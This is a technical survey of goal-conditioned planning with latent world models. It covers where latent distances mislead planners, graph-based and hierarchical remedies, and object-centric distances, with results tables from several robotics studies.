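A linear probe is a linear formula that researchers fit to recover some quantity, such as an object's position, from the latent. A good fit shows that the latent contains this information, but not that the latent distance reflects it. Suppose a latent has two coordinates, position on a scale from 0 to 1 and brightness from 0 to 10. A probe can recover the position perfectly, even though the Euclidean distance between two latents mostly reflects their difference in brightness.

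In Singh's experiment, a probe recovered the agent's position from the latents with an $R^2$ of 0.99, but latent distance had a correlation of only 0.43 with true distance. The latents therefore contained position information that latent distance reflected poorly. When the planner's objective used the probe's positions instead, success on distant goals rose from 26% to 88%, with the same encoder, predictor and search.

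More flexible probes can be even less informative. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict path lengths in a maze. It scored at least 0.997 whether it received the goal's raw coordinates, a random transformation of them or a learned representation. In a fixed maze, the goal's location determines the path length from every position, so the network can learn the map from any input that identifies the goal.

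Success rates have the reverse problem because they depend on every part of the system. As the previous section described, changing only the search method raised LeWorldModel's success rate on Push-T from 26% to 96%. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a higher success rate also doesn't show that one model judges plans better than another, because changing the model changes which candidates the search considers and which states the robot reaches.

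### Replacing the predictor with the simulator

The best way to separate these causes is to fix a set of candidate plans and run each one in the simulator. Each plan then has three scores: the latent distance the model predicts, the latent distance of the actual resulting image, and the true error. The following invented example has three plans for moving a block.

| Plan | Predicted latent distance | Latent distance of the real outcome | True error |
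|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 cm |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 cm |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | 6 cm |

The planner picks C, which leaves the block 6 cm off. With perfect predictions it would have picked B, which leaves the block 2 cm off, so the predictor accounts for 4 cm of the error. The best plan available was A, which leaves the block 1 cm off, so the distance accounts for another 1 cm. If some untried plan would have put the block exactly in place, the search accounts for the last centimetre.

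Lu and colleagues ran this test on LeWorldModel and DINO-WM, with 128 candidate plans per starting state. They attributed a failure to the predictor if choosing by the latent distance of each plan's real outcome would have given a nearly optimal plan, and to the distance if it wouldn't. Before further training, predictor failures occurred in 28% to 94% of states, depending on the model and task, and distance failures in at most 20%. However, the candidates came from the end of a search towards goals the rollout could reach, and a latent distance should do best in that setting.

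*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the ranking of all 300 candidates instead of only the best one. On Push-T, the rank correlation between LeWorldModel's latent distance and the true error rose from 0.19 to 0.63 when the distance was measured from real outcomes instead of predicted ones. For a two-joint arm that had to match a pose, it rose from 0.46 to 0.98. The distance therefore ranked the arm's outcomes almost perfectly, and nearly all the error came from the predictor. On Push-T the distance was also at fault, since the correlation was only 0.63 even with real outcomes.

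When the arm had to move a cube, the correlation was close to zero either way for all five types of model. Ties don't explain this, because four of the models still showed no correlation on the starting states where all 300 outcomes differed. Lu and colleagues found a low rate of distance failures across tasks that included this one, which seems to conflict with Min and colleagues' result. Both findings could hold if the distance separates outcomes that nearly match the goal image from the rest but can't put the rest in order.

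This kind of test also shows why prediction error is a poor measure of planning quality. If a model misplaces every outcome in roughly the same way, its error is large but the order of the plans may barely change. Lu and colleagues found two cases in which further training cut prediction error by 23%. With DINO-WM on Push-T, the extra training closed 57% of the gap between the planner's choices and those it would have made with perfect predictions. With LeWorldModel on the cube task, it closed only 8%, which could be due to chance.

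A more demanding version of the test lets the planner search inside the simulator, so its predictions are exact. Hu and colleagues tested pixel distance this way. In Sakib and colleagues' graph-planning paper, a latent planner with exact predictions succeeded in none of 72 attempts to manipulate objects. The same planner succeeded in 65 of them when its target was a frame 20 steps ahead in a demonstration. The search could evidently find the right actions, so the failure came from the distance to the final image.

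What a study can test depends on which parts it replaces. The simulator test by Alrasheed and colleagues in the previous section also replaced the latent distance with true distances, so it shows a limit of short rollouts scored by closeness to the target and doesn't test any encoder.

All versions need a simulator that can return to exactly the same state many times, which a real robot can't do. Using a frozen set of candidates can also make a bad distance look better than it is, because if the search missed every good plan as a result of using that distance, even the best candidate in the set is poor.

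### A random goal code that worked as well as exact path lengths

Sakib and colleagues' September 2026 study of goal representations shows that a policy given a goal latent as input can succeed even if distances between latents are meaningless.

The study tests an idea from *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025), which describes a goal by how many steps away it is from every other state. The paper proves that this description contains enough information for an optimal policy and ignores visual noise that doesn't affect how to reach the goal. In practice, the method uses a learned approximation of this description, which improved results in 20 tasks, some of them image-based.

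In a maze, the exact step counts are computable. Sakib and colleagues picked up to 256 landmarks, found the shortest path from each one to the goal, and gave the policy this list of path lengths as its description of the goal. They kept the training algorithm and the data the same, and compared three descriptions in a large maze with a simulated four-legged robot:

| Description of the goal | Success |
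|---|---|
| Learned approximation | 32.2% |
| Exact path lengths | 30.0% |
| Random numbers, fixed for each place in the maze | 31.9% |

The differences are well within the variation between training runs. The researchers also added increasing amounts of noise to the exact path lengths. Even when the noise put distant goals in roughly reverse order, success fell by no more than about 6 points with either of two learning algorithms, which is also within the variation between runs.

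Adding the same random code to the robot's description of its own position had a far larger effect, raising success to about 71%. Sakib and colleagues conclude that in these mazes the policy needed a clearer signal of where it was, and used the goal description for little more than telling goals apart.

However, the distance information was useful to a policy with a suitable architecture. When the network could use the agent's position to pick out relevant landmarks, exact path lengths gave 63.2% and the learned approximation 36.1%. The experiments also used coordinates and joint readings instead of images, and covered only navigation.

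A random code would still make a poor reward or planning cost. All the policies in the study learned from a separate success signal, which supplied the information about progress that the random code lacked. If each place's code is 256 random numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian, the Euclidean distance between the codes of any two different places is about 22.6, give or take 1, whether the places are one step apart or a hundred. An agent that received this distance as its reward could tell that it had arrived but would get no useful hint about which way to go.

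The result shows that a researcher can't tell whether an encoder's distances are meaningful by training a policy on its latents and checking whether the policy reaches its goals.

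## How far from the goal a latent distance stays informative

Latent distances tend to order states well near the goal and poorly further away. This happens even in simulated scenes with a fixed camera, constant lighting and no distractors, so visual clutter can't be the only cause.

### A dot, two rooms and a doorway

You et al. studied LeWorldModel in an arena seen from above, where a dot has to move from one room to the other through a doorway. Only the dot's position changes from image to image. The planner succeeded in 91% of attempts when the goal image came from 25 steps after the start of a recorded trajectory, 66% at 50 steps and 27% at 75. Recorded trajectories can wander, and the decline is steeper when goals are grouped by how far the dot has to travel, from 99.8% success for the nearest fifth of goals to 7.6% for the farthest fifth.

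In every failed attempt, the dot got stuck in one area. To find out why, the researchers placed it at each of 1,882 free positions, encoded the images and mapped each latent's distance to the goal latent. Because the images were real rather than predicted, the map depends only on the encoder and the distance formula. Latent distance is low around the goal, as it should be, but it is also low in some regions far away. In one failed attempt, the dot ended up in a far corner of its starting room. It was still 93 pixels from the goal by the shortest route, yet its latent distance was among the lowest 5% on the map.

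You and colleagues also compared latent distance with the length of the shortest route for one start and goal. The rank correlation was 0.91 within 12 pixels of the goal, but −0.17 over the whole arena. An attempt succeeds once the dot is within 16 pixels of the goal, so this example only shows the distance to be reliable where the task is already complete. The planner can still succeed from further away if some of its 25-action rollouts end inside that region.

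The pattern holds beyond this arena. In each of four tasks, a comparison of about 100 million pairs of frames showed that the typical latent distance rose with physical distance over a short range and then levelled off.

### Measuring along a curved surface

You and colleagues propose that the latents lie near a curved surface, and that Euclidean distance is measured along a straight line through the space around it. As a simple invented example, suppose the latents lie along a horseshoe, three quarters of a circle of radius 1, with the goal at one end.

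| Position along the horseshoe | 60° | 120° | 180° | 240° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance to the goal | 1.00 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| Distance along the curve | 1.05 | 2.09 | 3.14 | 4.19 | 4.71 |

An agent at the far end, at 270°, is a straight-line distance of 1.41 from the goal. As the agent moves along the path, this distance first rises to 2 and only drops below 1.41 once the agent passes 90°. A planner with short rollouts will therefore leave the agent where it is.

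Some direct evidence supports this account. The researchers drew two-dimensional maps of the latents using five standard methods. The three methods that rely on each latent's nearest neighbours recovered the floor plan, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 between distances on the map and distances in the arena. The other two, which are designed to preserve the overall spread of the latents or all the distances between them, folded the arena onto itself, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.32. The latents therefore contain the dot's position, but the long distances between them are misleading.

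The proposed remedy is to add up many short distances. The method encodes 5,000 recorded frames and links two of them if each is among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. A link is as long as the Euclidean distance between its two latents, and $D_{ij}$ is the length of the shortest path from frame $i$ to frame $j$. The planning cost is then

$$C(\hat z_H,z_g)=\min_{i,j}\big[\lVert \hat z_H-v_i\rVert+D_{ij}+\lVert v_j-z_g\rVert\big],$$

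where $v_i$ is one of the four frames nearest to the predicted latent and $v_j$ one of the four nearest to the goal latent. When the two latents are already close neighbours, the method uses their Euclidean distance directly. The encoder, the predictor and the search stay the same.

The table gives success rates for the nearest and farthest goals in each task, from 300 start-goal pairs per row. The middle column is a control explained below.

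| Task | Steps to the goal | Euclidean distance | Graph, straight lines between frames | Graph, shortest paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 25 | 91.4% | 86.6% | 99.8% |
| Two rooms | 75 | 27.3% | 41.3% | 94.6% |
| Two-joint arm | 25 | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Two-joint arm | 100 | 80.6% | 82.2% | 100% |
| Moving a cube | 25 | 47.6% | 44.1% | 57.9% |
| Moving a cube | 100 | 34.8% | 33.0% | 50.6% |
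| Push-T | 25 | 90.6% | 88.2% | 91.2% |
| Push-T | 100 | 12.8% | 9.8% | 27.9% |

Planning with the shortest-path cost nearly solves the first two tasks and helps with distant goals in the other two, but most attempts at Push-T still fail at 100 steps. Giving the Euclidean planner four times as many candidates added at most 3.2 percentage points in any task.

The graph could have helped simply because its cost includes the distance to a nearby recorded frame. This term penalises predicted latents that are unlike any real frame, which a search could otherwise exploit. The control keeps this penalty but replaces the path length $D_{ij}$ with the straight-line distance between the same two frames. This removes most of the benefit, so the gain comes mainly from measuring distance along the graph's paths.

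A second check replaced the learned predictor with the simulator to test whether the graph cost only made up for bad predictions. The graph cost still beat Euclidean distance by 16 to 81 points in eight of nine combinations of task and goal distance. Exact predictions made the Euclidean planner a little worse in the two-room task, where success for the nearest goals fell from 92% to 84%. In most of the failures, the dot stopped beside the doorway, where moving towards the goal at first raised the latent distance. You and colleagues suggest that prediction errors had sometimes made this move look better than it was. The predictor is therefore unlikely to explain LeWorldModel's weak two-room results, although Maes and colleagues had suspected that it did.

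A single false link in the graph can create a path through a wall. In one training run, a graph contained two such links, and the planner succeeded in 16% of the attempts whose shortest path used them, compared with 96% of the others. The start and goal images also came from recordings used to train the world model, so the results don't show how well the method would work in unfamiliar places.

### The same decay in mazes

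Sakib and colleagues found a similar loss of direction in mazes and tested whether a different encoder would avoid it. They used the neighbour-ordering test, in which guessing scores 0.5, and counted hops on a graph built from true positions. One hop is roughly five actions.

The comparison covered six representations of the same frames. Two came from the general-purpose encoders DINOv2 and V-JEPA 2, two from CLIP and SigLIP, which were trained to match images with captions, and one from LeWorldModel. The sixth was the raw image shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The table gives the range of scores across all six.

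| Hops from the goal | Medium maze | Two rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85–0.98 | 0.88–0.99 |
| 6 | 0.52–0.65 | 0.50–0.57 |

At twelve hops in the maze, LeWorldModel scored 0.44, slightly worse than guessing. The standard LeWorldModel tests use goals 25 actions away, or about five hops, which helps explain why their success rates are much higher than those for distant goals. Across 20 combinations of task and goal distance, LeWorldModel's success rate had a rank correlation of −0.90 with the number of hops to the goal.

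More training made little difference. Over ten passes through the data from a larger maze, LeWorldModel's score at six hops rose from 0.55 to 0.57, while raw pixels scored 0.59.

Sakib and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't need a graph. They took a frame from a recording and a goal later in the same recording, then tested whether the latent distance to the goal was smaller after moving five actions forward than after moving five actions back. In the medium maze, it was smaller after the forward move 98% of the time when the goal was 15 actions away, 66% at 30 actions and 32% at 50. A recorded route isn't always the shortest, so moving forward is sometimes the wrong choice, but that is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

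The decay was slower in tasks with objects. LeWorldModel still scored 0.74 on Push-T six hops from the goal, but it reached only 5% of goals 150 steps away. Sakib and colleagues attribute this low success rate mainly to the latent distance giving too little weight to the block, which is a separate problem from how far from the goal the distance stays informative.

The same weakness seems to appear outside simulation. *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (Chahe, Cai and Zhou, 2026) shows an example from real robot recordings in which DINO-WM's cost is nearly flat around the correct plan.

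### Rollouts that end before the target

Alrasheed and colleagues measured the plannable range, the distance from the goal within which an expert's actions reliably rank ahead of random ones, for robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer. With frozen encoders and five-step rollouts, the range was five or ten steps, depending on the encoder, while the expert needed 16 to 53 steps to finish the tasks. On recordings from a real robot, the range was between zero and five steps.

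Longer rollouts extended this range, but making the predictor 81 times larger didn't. With a target 20 steps away and a five-step rollout, an average of 33% of the random action sequences ranked ahead of the expert's. With a 20-step rollout, none of them did, but 13% to 35% of the harder alternatives, made by altering the expert's actions, still ranked ahead, depending on the encoder.

Longer rollouts also helped the robot finish its tasks. When it planned directly towards the final image, it succeeded in 30% of attempts with five-step rollouts and 47% with thirty-step rollouts, even though the longer rollouts used fewer candidates to keep the amount of computation the same. With the full number of candidates, thirty-step rollouts succeeded in 52% of attempts.

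The fall from 92% to 41% in their test with a perfect simulator and true distances shows that short rollouts can fail even without an encoder. When the researchers then extended the simulated rollouts from five steps to twenty on eight of the tasks, again with no extra computation, success rose from 4% to 46%.

The true distance in this test is still a straight-line distance, which combines the differences in hand position, gripper opening and object position. It can therefore grow during a necessary detour, just as a latent distance can.

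### Curvature, walls or short rollouts

You et al. attribute the loss of information far from the goal to the curved arrangement of the latents, Sakib et al. to walls and corridors, and Alrasheed et al. to rollouts that don't reach the target. All three probably contribute, but the evidence for each comes from different tasks.

The best evidence for curvature comes from the two-joint arm. It has no walls to go around, yet Euclidean distance became less reliable for distant goals, and the shortest-path cost corrected this. The folded maps of the two-room latents also suggest curvature. You et al. compared those maps with straight-line distances in the arena, which ignore the wall, so the wall alone can't explain the mismatch.

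Singh's experiment suggests that curvature is also a large part of the two-room problem, because the decoded-position cost raised success from 26% to 88% even though it ignores the wall. However, some of Singh's goals may have been in the starting room, whereas You and colleagues used only goals in the other room.

Walls matter with some encoders. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) used a frozen I-JEPA encoder in a similar two-room task. The planner reached 21 of 25 goals in the starting room but only 6 of 25 in the other room. When the wall blocked the straight line to the goal, it reached 4 of 23. Goals in the other room also tend to be further away, so the comparison doesn't completely separate the effect of the wall from that of distance.

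Sakib and colleagues go further and argue that a short range is inherent in comparing two whole images across walls, because raw pixel distance stops indicating the way to the goal as quickly as trained encoders' distances do. But pixel distance would have this problem even in an empty room, because it hardly grows once the dot no longer overlaps its target. Trained encoders can also have a longer range. In *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) trained encoders whose Euclidean distances closely track distance along the route around the wall of a U-shaped maze.

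The evidence that rollout length matters is strongest in the robot-arm tasks, where Alrasheed and colleagues changed it directly. It also seems to matter in the two-room task. For goals 75 steps away, Sakib and colleagues raised LeWorldModel's success from 31% to 77% by combining longer rollouts, a larger search and a cost based on the closest approach to the goal. The larger search probably contributed little, given You and colleagues' results from adding candidates. In the medium maze, the same changes raised success to only 28%. Goals there were typically 34 hops away, so even the longer rollouts probably ended well short of them.

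The latent distance only has to be accurate near the goal if a rollout reaches the goal, but if the rollout ends earlier, the distance has to be accurate wherever it ends, and curvature and detours make it less accurate there. A system can therefore use a closer target, use longer rollouts or learn a better distance.

### Giving the planner a nearer target

The simplest way to test a nearer target is to take subgoals from a demonstration. Alrasheed and colleagues kept the five-step rollouts but replaced the final goal image with a frame five steps ahead in an expert's recording of the same episode. Success rose from 30% to 76%. A robot wouldn't normally have such a recording, so this shows what good subgoals could achieve but doesn't provide a way to get them.

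Graph Anchors, a planner by Sakib and colleagues, takes subgoals from the world model's training data. It links recorded frames into a graph and finds the shortest path from the current frame to the goal. It then aims for a frame six hops along that path, close enough that latent distance still gives some information about which way to move. Each time it replans, it chooses a new target based on its current position.

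For goals 200 steps away in the medium maze, changing only the target raised success from 12% to 85%. Changing only the scoring rule, so that the planner counted its closest approach to the final goal, resulted in 9% success. Placing the target too far ahead caused the original problem again, and success fell to 35% with targets twelve hops away.

Sakib and colleagues also compared their method with their own implementation of the shortest-path cost from You and colleagues. Graph Anchors has one setting for navigation and another for tasks with contact. The contact setting places the target two hops ahead and discourages jumps between recordings. The column headings give the number of steps to the goal.

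| Planner | Two rooms, 75 | Medium maze, 200 | Large maze, 400 | Push-T, 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 31% | 13% | 10% | 5% |
| Shortest-path cost | 99% | 100% | 24% | 11% |
| Graph Anchors, navigation | 93% | 85% | 76% | 30% |
| Graph Anchors, contact | 100% | 94% | 13% | 71% |

The shortest-path cost was excellent in the two smaller navigation tasks. Because it stores a distance for every pair of frames, it could use only 5,000 of the large maze's roughly 200,000 frames, and 9.5% of the links in that graph were false shortcuts. Graph Anchors, with its navigation setting, did better than the shortest-path cost in the large maze and on Push-T. But its best Push-T result needed the contact setting, which did poorly in the large maze, so users must know in advance which kind of task the robot faces to get the best results.

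### Planning at two speeds

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) predicts subgoals instead of looking them up, using a second world model that predicts further ahead in each step. A learned network compresses a sequence of ordinary actions into a short vector, called a macro-action, and the second model predicts the latent that follows it. The upper planner searches for macro-actions that lead to the goal. The first predicted latent in the resulting plan becomes the target for a lower planner, which chooses the ordinary actions.

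On Push-T, this raised DINO-WM's success rate from 17% to 61% for goals 75 steps away. In the hardest set of unfamiliar mazes, PLDM's success rate rose from 44% to 83%.

On a real robot arm, V-JEPA 2-AC never completed pick-and-place from a single goal image. With the second level, it succeeded in 70% of trials with a cup and 60% with a box. These rates are close to the 80% and 65% that V-JEPA 2-AC reached in earlier tests when people supplied the intermediate images. Many of the remaining failures were near misses or errors in judging depth.

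The upper planner still scores its plans by latent distance to the final goal, so its success on pick-and-place suggests that this distance can be good enough for planning when the rollout covers the whole detour. Longer prediction steps also reduce the build-up of errors. For predictions more than 1.5 seconds ahead, one step of the upper model was more accurate than many steps of the lower one.

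### Training a better distance

Temporal straightening changes the encoder so that recorded trajectories bend less in latent space. Let $v_t=z_{t+1}-z_t$ be the movement between two consecutive latents. Wang and colleagues add the following term to the usual prediction loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{curv}}=1-\frac{v_t^{\top}v_{t+1}}{\lVert v_t\rVert\,\lVert v_{t+1}\rVert}.$$

This measure of curvature is 0 when two successive movements point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when the second reverses the first. Along a straight trajectory, the distance between the two ends equals the sum of the lengths of the steps between them, so Euclidean distance would measure the length of the route.

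For goals within 25 steps in the U-shaped maze, with no replanning allowed, this term raised the success rate of a model built on DINOv2 features from 44% to 94%. In the medium maze, with goals 50 steps away and replanning allowed, it raised the model's success rate from 72% to 88%. An encoder trained from scratch improved from 48% to 99% in the same test.

Some of these gains may come from easier search rather than better distances. The planner used gradient descent, and Wang and colleagues prove that straighter trajectories make this kind of search easier in a simplified linear system. Straightening also helped the cross-entropy method, so the benefit isn't limited to gradient descent.

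It did little for distant goals on Push-T. At 50 steps, success changed from 27% to 24% with DINOv2 features and from 29% to 33% with the encoder trained from scratch, and both changes are within the variation between test sets. Wang and colleagues also point out that Euclidean distance is the same in both directions, so it is a poor fit for actions that are hard or impossible to undo.

Mylonas and Spyropoulos instead leave the encoder unchanged and train a small network that adjusts its latents only when the planner compares them with the goal. They first collect attempts that start close to the goal, where the original distance works, and then attempts from gradually further away. The network learns mainly from the order of frames in successful attempts. In their two-room task, the success rate rose from 54% to 98%. When they moved the wall and the doorway without retraining the network,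 the adjusted distance still put 86% of position pairs in the right order, compared with 72% for the original distance.

Other methods directly learn a planning objective based on step count or reachability. For example, *Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained LeWorldModel on longer predictions and on whether the agent can reach a state within a given number of steps, which raised success from 53% to 84% on a task with a wall.

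## Small objects that the encoder or the distance neglects

A latent distance can also fail close to the goal, because the object that decides success may be a small part of the image. On Push-T, Sakib and colleagues found that LeWorldModel's planner often moves the pusher to its position in the goal image without moving the block to its own.

The distance to a goal image may barely change when a small object moves, for two possible reasons. The latent may not contain the object's position, in which case no distance formula can help. Or the latent may contain the position but the distance hardly depends on it, which a different distance could fix. Failed attempts look the same in both cases, so researchers use a linear probe to check whether the latent contains the position.

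### Why a reconstruction loss can drop a small object

In an image of 84 by 84 pixels, a puck of 5 by 5 pixels covers 25 of the 7,056 pixels, or 0.35%. If the puck has brightness 1 and the table has brightness 0, a decoder that draws bare table in place of the puck adds 25 to the squared error. An error of 0.06 in the brightness of every pixel would add about the same amount.

In a variational autoencoder, storing the puck's position also adds to the loss. With a decoder variance of 1, leaving the puck out adds 12.5. Storing its position to within about a pixel adds roughly 3.1 per coordinate to the penalty term (the logarithm of 23, the standard deviation of the puck's position in pixels). With two coordinates and RIG's weight of $\beta=5$, that comes to 31, so training would favour an encoder that drops the puck. For an 8 by 8 puck, the two amounts would be roughly equal. Leaving out a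 larger object adds more to the loss, which is presumably why drawing a larger sphere around the cube helped Pong and colleagues in their lifting task.

*Dreaming* (Okada and Taniguchi, 2020) showed that such losses happen in practice. The paper studied Dreamer, an agent that learns a world model by reconstructing images and trains its policy in imagined rollouts. In five simulated tasks, including inserting a millimetre-sized connector into a socket, the decoded images misplaced or omitted small or thin objects. Dreamer received a true reward in all five tasks, so a bad latent distance can't explain its failures. It scored 8 when a two-joint arm had to reach a small target and 947 when the target was larger.

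Okada and Taniguchi's agent has no decoder. It trains the encoder by matching predicted latents to the right images among many others, and it crops the images at random. It beat Dreamer on all five tasks and scored 868 with the small target. However, removing the decoder wasn't enough by itself, because the agent scored only 11 with the small target without the random crops. They didn't test Dreamer with crops, so the decoded images are better evidence of lost objects than the scores are.

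The new training loss also caused the encoder to drop useful information. In a running task, the camera follows the robot, so the chequered floor shows how fast the robot is moving. The floor pattern disappeared from the new agent's latents, and the agent scored 566 against Dreamer's 781. Okada and Taniguchi suspect that the robot's pose was enough to tell the images apart, so the encoder did not need to store the floor.

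### An object that is in the latent but barely counts

To measure how much an object counts, Sakib and colleagues used Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They tested the world model that Terver and colleagues had released, which represents each image as 256 patch vectors from a frozen DINOv2 encoder. In the simulator, they could move the hand and the object separately. For 30 placements per task, they computed an exchange rate:

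$$\frac{\text{latent distance when only the hand is 5 cm off}}{\text{latent distance when only the object is off target by its success tolerance}}.$$

A rate above 1 means that correcting a 5 cm error in the hand's position lowers the planning cost more than finishing the task does. The trained encoder's rate was between 2.6 and 14 in all nine tasks that involved an object. The rate for raw pixels was between 6.3 and 35, so the encoder reduced the imbalance but did not remove it. CLIP, SigLIP and V-JEPA 2 also had rates above 1, except in one task where CLIP's rate was about 1.

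The robot covered about half of the image but accounted for 72% to 79% of the squared distance between the start and goal images, so a robot patch contributed on average about three times as much as a patch elsewhere. Yet the same latents contained the object's position precisely enough to recognise success, since a linear formula could recover it with an error of 0.14 to 0.77 times the success tolerance.

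This imbalance helps explain why, in the simulator test described earlier, the planner failed in all 72 episodes of six object tasks, including pressing a button and opening a drawer, when it aimed for the final image. It succeeded in 65 of the 72 when it aimed for a demonstration frame 20 steps ahead. On other tasks, aiming for the final image worked well. The planner closed a drawer every time and succeeded in 96% of attempts at a task that depended only on the arm.

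The nearby frame helps because, over such a short stretch, matching the recorded arm pose moves the object as it moved in the recording. Graph Anchors relies on the same effect in tasks with contact. Pushing remained the hardest task, at 50%.

The exchange rate alone probably doesn't explain the failure in all 72 episodes. The hand usually has to reach the object before the object can move, and the distance to the final image may not decrease as the hand approaches, even if it weights the object heavily. A nearby target solves both problems, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

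On Push-T, it is also hard to tell whether latent distance performs poorly because it neglects the block or because the goal is far away. A linear formula recovers the block's position from LeWorldModel's latent almost perfectly ($R^2=0.98$), but latent distance ordered pairs of states correctly by block progress only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 80% when the block was near its target and 50% at medium distances.

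### Position as 0.6% of the distance

The two-room arena gives an even more extreme example. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*, fitted a linear formula that recovers the dot's two coordinates from LeWorldModel's latent almost perfectly ($R^2=0.998$). Let $P$ be the projection onto the latent directions that this formula uses, and let $\delta=\hat z_H-z_g$ be the difference between the predicted and goal latents. The planning cost then splits into two parts:

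$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2=\lVert P\delta\rVert^2+\lVert(I-P)\delta\rVert^2 .$$

The position part of the distance, $\lVert P\delta\rVert^2$, made up only 0.5% to 0.7% of the total. Its two directions, out of 192, would make up about 1% if all directions contributed equally. Planning succeeded in 1.7% of attempts with the whole distance, 1.7% with the remainder, $\lVert(I-P)\delta\rVert^2$, and 90.8% with the position part alone. A much larger search with the whole distance succeeded in only 2.5%.

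This doesn't mean that a large object outweighed a small one, because hardly anything except the dot moves in this arena. Much of the remainder probably also depends on the dot's position, but through a curved relationship, as You and colleagues' maps suggest.

### Measuring distance on the object alone

One remedy is to remove everything except the object before encoding the image. In *ROLL*, the robot first moves at random in a scene without objects while a camera records 2,000 images. A background model learns how each pixel normally looks, and any pixel that looks different must belong to the robot. These pixels are the labels used to train a network to recognise the robot. When objects are on the table, the system subtracts the background and the robot, leaving only the objects.

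A separate encoder learns to reconstruct these cut-out images. The reward is the negative squared distance between this encoder's latents for the current and goal images. The policy still receives a latent of the full scene so that it has the arm's position.

Cutting out the object also addresses the reconstruction problem, since the encoder no longer has to represent the arm or the table in its latent. A less drastic option would be to apply the reconstruction loss only to a window around the object. In a window of 20 by 20 pixels, the 5 by 5 puck would cover 6.25% of the area, about 18 times its share of the full image. But a person or another network would have to choose where the window goes.

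A cut-out image is empty when the arm hides the object. *ROLL* therefore passes the object latents through a recurrent network, which can use earlier frames to work out where a hidden object is. To train it, the researchers delete some of the object's pixels in frame $t$ of a sequence of length $T$ and minimise

$$\frac{1}{T-t+1}\sum_{i=t}^{T}\lVert z_i-z_i^{*}\rVert^2,$$

where $z_i$ is the latent from the intact sequence and $z_i^{*}$ the latent from the damaged one. In a test that deleted 85% of a puck's pixels, the puck's estimated position was off by about 1 cm. The error was 2.2 cm without this loss and 3.1 cm with no recurrent network at all.

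In simulation, *ROLL* learned faster than Skew-Fit and ended with the object closer to its target in four of five tasks. In the fifth, door opening, the two methods finished about level. The difference was largest in two tasks with hurdles on the table. In those tasks, when the goal image showed the arm and the puck in different places, Skew-Fit's policy matched the arm's position in the image instead of the puck's.

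Some of this advantage may come from better training images. *ROLL*'s object encoder trained on images with the object in random places, while Skew-Fit's encoder started from images that a random policy had collected. *ROLL* therefore had more varied images of the object and more varied practice goals.

### One latent per object

Another remedy is to give each object its own latent, so that the arm no longer gets more weight just because it is larger. The system then has to match the latents in the current image to those in the goal image. Suppose a red cube at position 0 should go to 5, and a blue cube at position 4 should go to 1. Pairing each cube with the nearest goal position gives a total distance of 2, although the cubes have to travel 8. The matching therefore has to take appearance into account.

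Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2020), in *Self-Supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-Centric Representations*, first tried to avoid this problem by tracking objects from frame to frame. Their agent, SMORL, learned to hold the arm exactly over the object. The tracker then confused the two, so the agent could earn the reward by moving the arm to the object's goal.

They switched to matching by appearance. In SMORL, each object's latent has a "what" part for its appearance and a "where" part for its position and size. If $k$ is the object in the current image whose appearance is closest to the goal object's, the reward is

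$$r=\begin{cases}-\lVert z_k^{\text{where}}-z_g^{\text{where}}\rVert & \text{if }\lVert z_k^{\text{what}}-z_g^{\text{what}}\rVert<\alpha,\\ r_{\text{none}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The fixed penalty $r_{\text{none}}$ discourages the agent from hiding the object. At test time, SMORL splits the goal image into objects and works on them one at a time. It rearranged pucks much better than RIG and Skew-Fit, but did much worse than an agent that had the true positions.

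Working on one object at a time can fail when objects get in each other's way. Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024), in *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, therefore use a policy that takes all the objects into account together. Their encoder describes an image as a set of small latents called particles, each with a position $p$ and an appearance. For a particle $x$ in the current image, let $y(x)$ be the goal particle that looks most like it, and define $x(y)$ the same way in the other direction. Apart from a correction for particles that share a match, their distance can take the form

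$$d(X,Y)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\lVert p_x-p_{y(x)}\rVert+\frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y\in Y}\lVert p_y-p_{x(y)}\rVert .$$

This would still count the robot's own particles. To remove them, the researchers spent five minutes labelling the particles in 20 images and trained a small classifier to recognise the objects.

They also trained the same policy with a reward based on the cubes' true positions. The policy received images in both cases, so the difference in performance shows how much worse it learns with the image-based reward.

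| Cubes to push | True reward | Particle distance | SMORL's reward and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.8% | 76.5% | 83.8% |
| 3 | 91.9% | 58.0% | 50.9% |

Haramati and colleagues think the loss comes from noisy particles and hidden cubes, and at least one cube is more likely to be hidden when there are more of them. They also found that their encoder represents unfamiliar colours as familiar ones, such as brown as green. Two different cubes can then end up with the same colour, which makes matching by appearance ambiguous.

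Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke (2026), in *Slot-MPC*, use object latents for planning. Their encoder divides each image among four latents, called slots. The planning cost uses the pairing of predicted and goal slots with the smallest total distance:

$$C=\min_{\sigma}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\lVert \hat s_{\sigma(n)}-s_{g,n}\rVert^2,$$

where $\sigma$ runs over all possible pairings. The sum includes every slot, so the arm and the background still count. The planner starts from the actions of a policy trained on demonstrations and improves them by gradient descent. The table shows success rates over 50 episodes for each version of the system.

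| Version | Button | Lever | Stacking | Square nut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 64% | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| Policy alone, without planning | 64% | 52% | 36% | 18% |
| One latent for the whole scene | 62% | 48% | 20% | 4% |
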